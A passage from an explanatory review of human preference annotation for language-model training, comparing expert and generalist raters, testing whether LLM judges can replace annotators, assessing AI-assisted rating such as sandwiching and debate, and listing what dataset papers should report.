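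*PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains models to handle private information, gives an LLM judge each prompt's separate annotations from two to six people. The judge uses them when comparing new responses to the same prompt, which gives it access to disagreements that an average would hide. This only works for prompts that people have already annotated, so the project also tests a reward model that learns from all the annotations and can score responses to unannotated prompts.

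A reward model can also take the rater pool as an input, which lets it learn a separate score gap between two responses for each pool. In the earlier mixed-pool example, an ordinary model learned a single gap that fitted neither pool. A model that predicts a range of scores, like the one Zhang and colleagues trained, can show that raters differ but not which pool prefers which response.

The developer still has to choose which pool's score to use for training. It might use the experts' score for medical questions and the generalists' for travel advice. Each pool must also supply enough labels to learn from, and expert labels are expensive. *PrefMoE* (2026) tests a related design that combines several sub-models, but on simulated robots, so it offers little guidance about language.

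### Do expert labels train better models?

There is very little direct evidence, because published experiments from 2025 and 2026 rarely, if ever, train otherwise identical models on expert and generalist labels for the same comparisons. The rubric comparison by Gunjal and colleagues comes closest, but it compared experts' rubrics with those from a language model, not generalists.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models and automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further. If so, generalist labels would add little in those cases. The argument applies when raters judge quality that someone else can verify, but it is much weaker when the developer wants to know what ordinary users like.

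Researchers could use MultiPref to compare expert and generalist labels directly, by training one reward model on the two expert labels for each comparison and another on the two generalist labels, with the same settings. They would need to test both models on responses with independently verified errors, because a test set labelled by experts would favour the model trained on expert labels. They should also report results by subject, since expert labels might help with medicine but make no difference to poetry.

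### One trusted expert or several?

Hamel Husain, a machine-learning engineer who advises companies on testing AI products, recommends avoiding most of these procedures. AI Evals FAQ's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) advises small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" with the final word on quality. This might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a legal product. The expert can take advice, but nobody has to reconcile conflicting labels. If a company feels it needs five experts to judge one conversation, its product's scope may be too broad.

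This is good advice for a team that needs to improve a product quickly, because one person can apply a consistent standard and explain it to the engineers. A company is also entitled to decide what its own product should be like. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes this use of raters, which extends the designers' judgement, from using them as evidence about the right answer.

The advice to rely on one expert is riskier when the label is meant as evidence, because a project with one expert can't tell a professional standard from a personal habit. The psychiatrists' conflict over boundaries showed this. Limiting the product's scope wouldn't have prevented that conflict, since they were all judging mental health responses.

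Husain accepts that companies working across several fields or cultures may need several raters and should then measure their agreement. As a compromise, a project can let one expert decide and, with little extra work, have a second expert independently label 100 of the same items. If they agree on 75, the true agreement rate is probably between about 66% and 84%. The disagreements are more useful than the rate, because the first expert can decide whether each one reveals a mistake, a gap in the instructions or a choice the company should make openly.

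### Replacing raters with an LLM judge

A project that finds both pools too expensive or too noisy may want to use an LLM judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a way to decide whether that is justified. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items. The analyst then follows these steps:

1. Set one person aside.
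2. For each item, count how many of the remaining people agree with the judge, and how many agree with the person set aside.
3. Work out how often the judge did at least as well as that person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus a margin, ε. The margin makes allowance for the judge being cheaper.
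5. Repeat for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the judge does better than one person on 20 of 100 items, the person does better on 25, and they tie on 55. The judge then does at least as well as the person on 75% of items, and the person does at least as well as the judge on 80%. A margin of 0.1 lowers the threshold for the judge from 80% to 70%, and its 75% isn't significantly above that (*p* = 0.23). A margin of 0.2 lowers the threshold to 60%, and the judge is significantly above it (*p* = 0.01).

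*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more and are more reliable. The judge could therefore replace experts but not crowdworkers if all the raters gave results like these. Researchers can justify a smaller margin where mistakes would do serious harm, and *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, used 0.15 for its reviewers.

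A judge gets the best possible result by always predicting the majority label, so whether it passes depends on what the majority believes. The table compares two judges on the earlier 100 pairs of programs, one that is always right and one that picks the tidy, broken program on all the hard pairs. For each judge, it gives a typical person's figure minus the judge's. This difference must be below the margin for the judge to pass.

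| Judge | Compared with generalists (ε = 0.1) | Compared with experts (ε = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.108, fails | −0.045, passes |
| Wrong on all hard pairs | −0.052, passes | 0.135, passes with enough items |

A test that compares judges with generalists rejects the perfect judge and accepts the one that shares the generalists' mistake. Hiring experts lets the perfect judge pass, but the flawed judge still passes too, because the margin is wide enough for a judge with 80% accuracy to replace people with 95% accuracy. A project that cares about the hard pairs should test them separately or use a smaller margin.

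The choice of rater pool also affects simple agreement rates. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with lay raters 80% of the time on both nutrition and mental health, but with dietitians only 64% of the time and with psychologists 60%. Each subject had only 25 prompts. Across both subjects, GPT-4 agreed with lay raters on 40 of 50 prompts and with experts on 31, which suggests a real difference, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

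The original test needs each person to label many items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 288 people labelled ten pairs each, far too few to test the judge against any one of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The analyst repeats this on many random samples and passes the judge if disagreement almost certainly rises by less than 10%. On MultiPref, human alpha was 0.28, which means disagreement was 0.72, so alpha could fall by at most 0.072.

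Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35.3%). Choosing the best prompt for each model raised the pass rate to 47.3%. On a set of photographs with known labels, people were right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right.

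The new test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with people, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. A pass against a mixed pool can hide a poor match with one group. On safety ratings of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. Omar and colleagues recommend testing groups separately, which needs at least three labels per item from each group. MultiPref has only two experts and two generalists per comparison, so any three labels include both groups, and a pass there doesn't show that a judge can replace either group.

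### Giving generalists AI help

A project can also try to close the gap by giving generalists an AI assistant. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing such help through *sandwiching*. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. Non-experts use the model to do the task, and experts then judge the results.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects, or on long texts they had too little time to read. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than people without it. The experiment used existing answer keys instead of experts, so it tested whether help improves accuracy, not whether it brings people's preferences closer to an expert's.

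Later studies tried more structured help. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In the same year, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI gave contractors model-written criticisms of code. The contractors and the model together found about as many bugs as the model alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist. Both studies used models that are now old, on tasks where someone could establish the right answer.

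One problem with good assistance is that raters have less reason to check it. Suppose a rater earns $1 for each correct label and the assistant is right 95% of the time. Accepting every suggestion earns the rater 95 cents per item on average, so perfect checking adds only 5 cents. If the assistant improves to 99%, perfect checking adds 1 cent.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes adding *sentinel* items, which the assistant deliberately answers wrong, and paying raters a bonus for correcting them. If 10% of items are sentinels and the bonus is $1, a rater who checks carefully can earn an extra 10 cents per item on average, however accurate the assistant is on the other items. The project has to pay for creating the errors and verifying the right answers. The proposal also assumes that more effort makes a rater more likely to catch a mistake, which may not be true of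 a generalist checking a drug interaction.

For preference labels, a reasonable target is for an assisted generalist to agree with an expert as often as another expert does. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, that would be 75% for dietitians and 72% for psychologists. The trial should also test unassisted generalists and the assistant alone, since the project doesn't need the generalists if they only repeat the assistant's recommendations. Ideally, the assistant and the model that wrote the responses should come from different developers, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

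### What a dataset paper should report

Many of the comparisons in this field are impossible because researchers discarded information that they once had. Eleven of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected didn't meet the requirements of the original annotator test. A dataset paper should report at least the following:

| Information | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Hiring criteria, screening tests, training and pay for each pool | Judge what "expert" means and whether raters had time to check facts |
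| Number of raters, and labels per comparison from each pool | Check whether a few people supplied most of the labels |
| Full instructions, label scale and tie option | Tell different readings of the question from different tastes |
| How the software ordered the responses | Rule out a shared preference for one position |
| Agreement within and between pools, before any filtering | Separate noise from a difference between the pools |
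| Share of labels, comparisons and raters removed, with reasons | See how much of the agreement the filter created |
| Rules for ties and split votes, and the denominator of each rate | Compare reversal rates across studies |
| Rules on discussion and AI use | Judge whether the labels are independent |
| Results for any repeated items | Estimate how consistent each rater is |

Researchers should also publish the individual labels, each marked with the rater's pool and an anonymous code for the rater. Without the codes, nobody can check whether one unusual person caused the gap between pools. In a small expert pool, a few details such as age, employer and specialty may be enough to identify someone. Publishing the hiring criteria for the pool and only a code for each person would usually protect raters' privacy and still allow the analysis.
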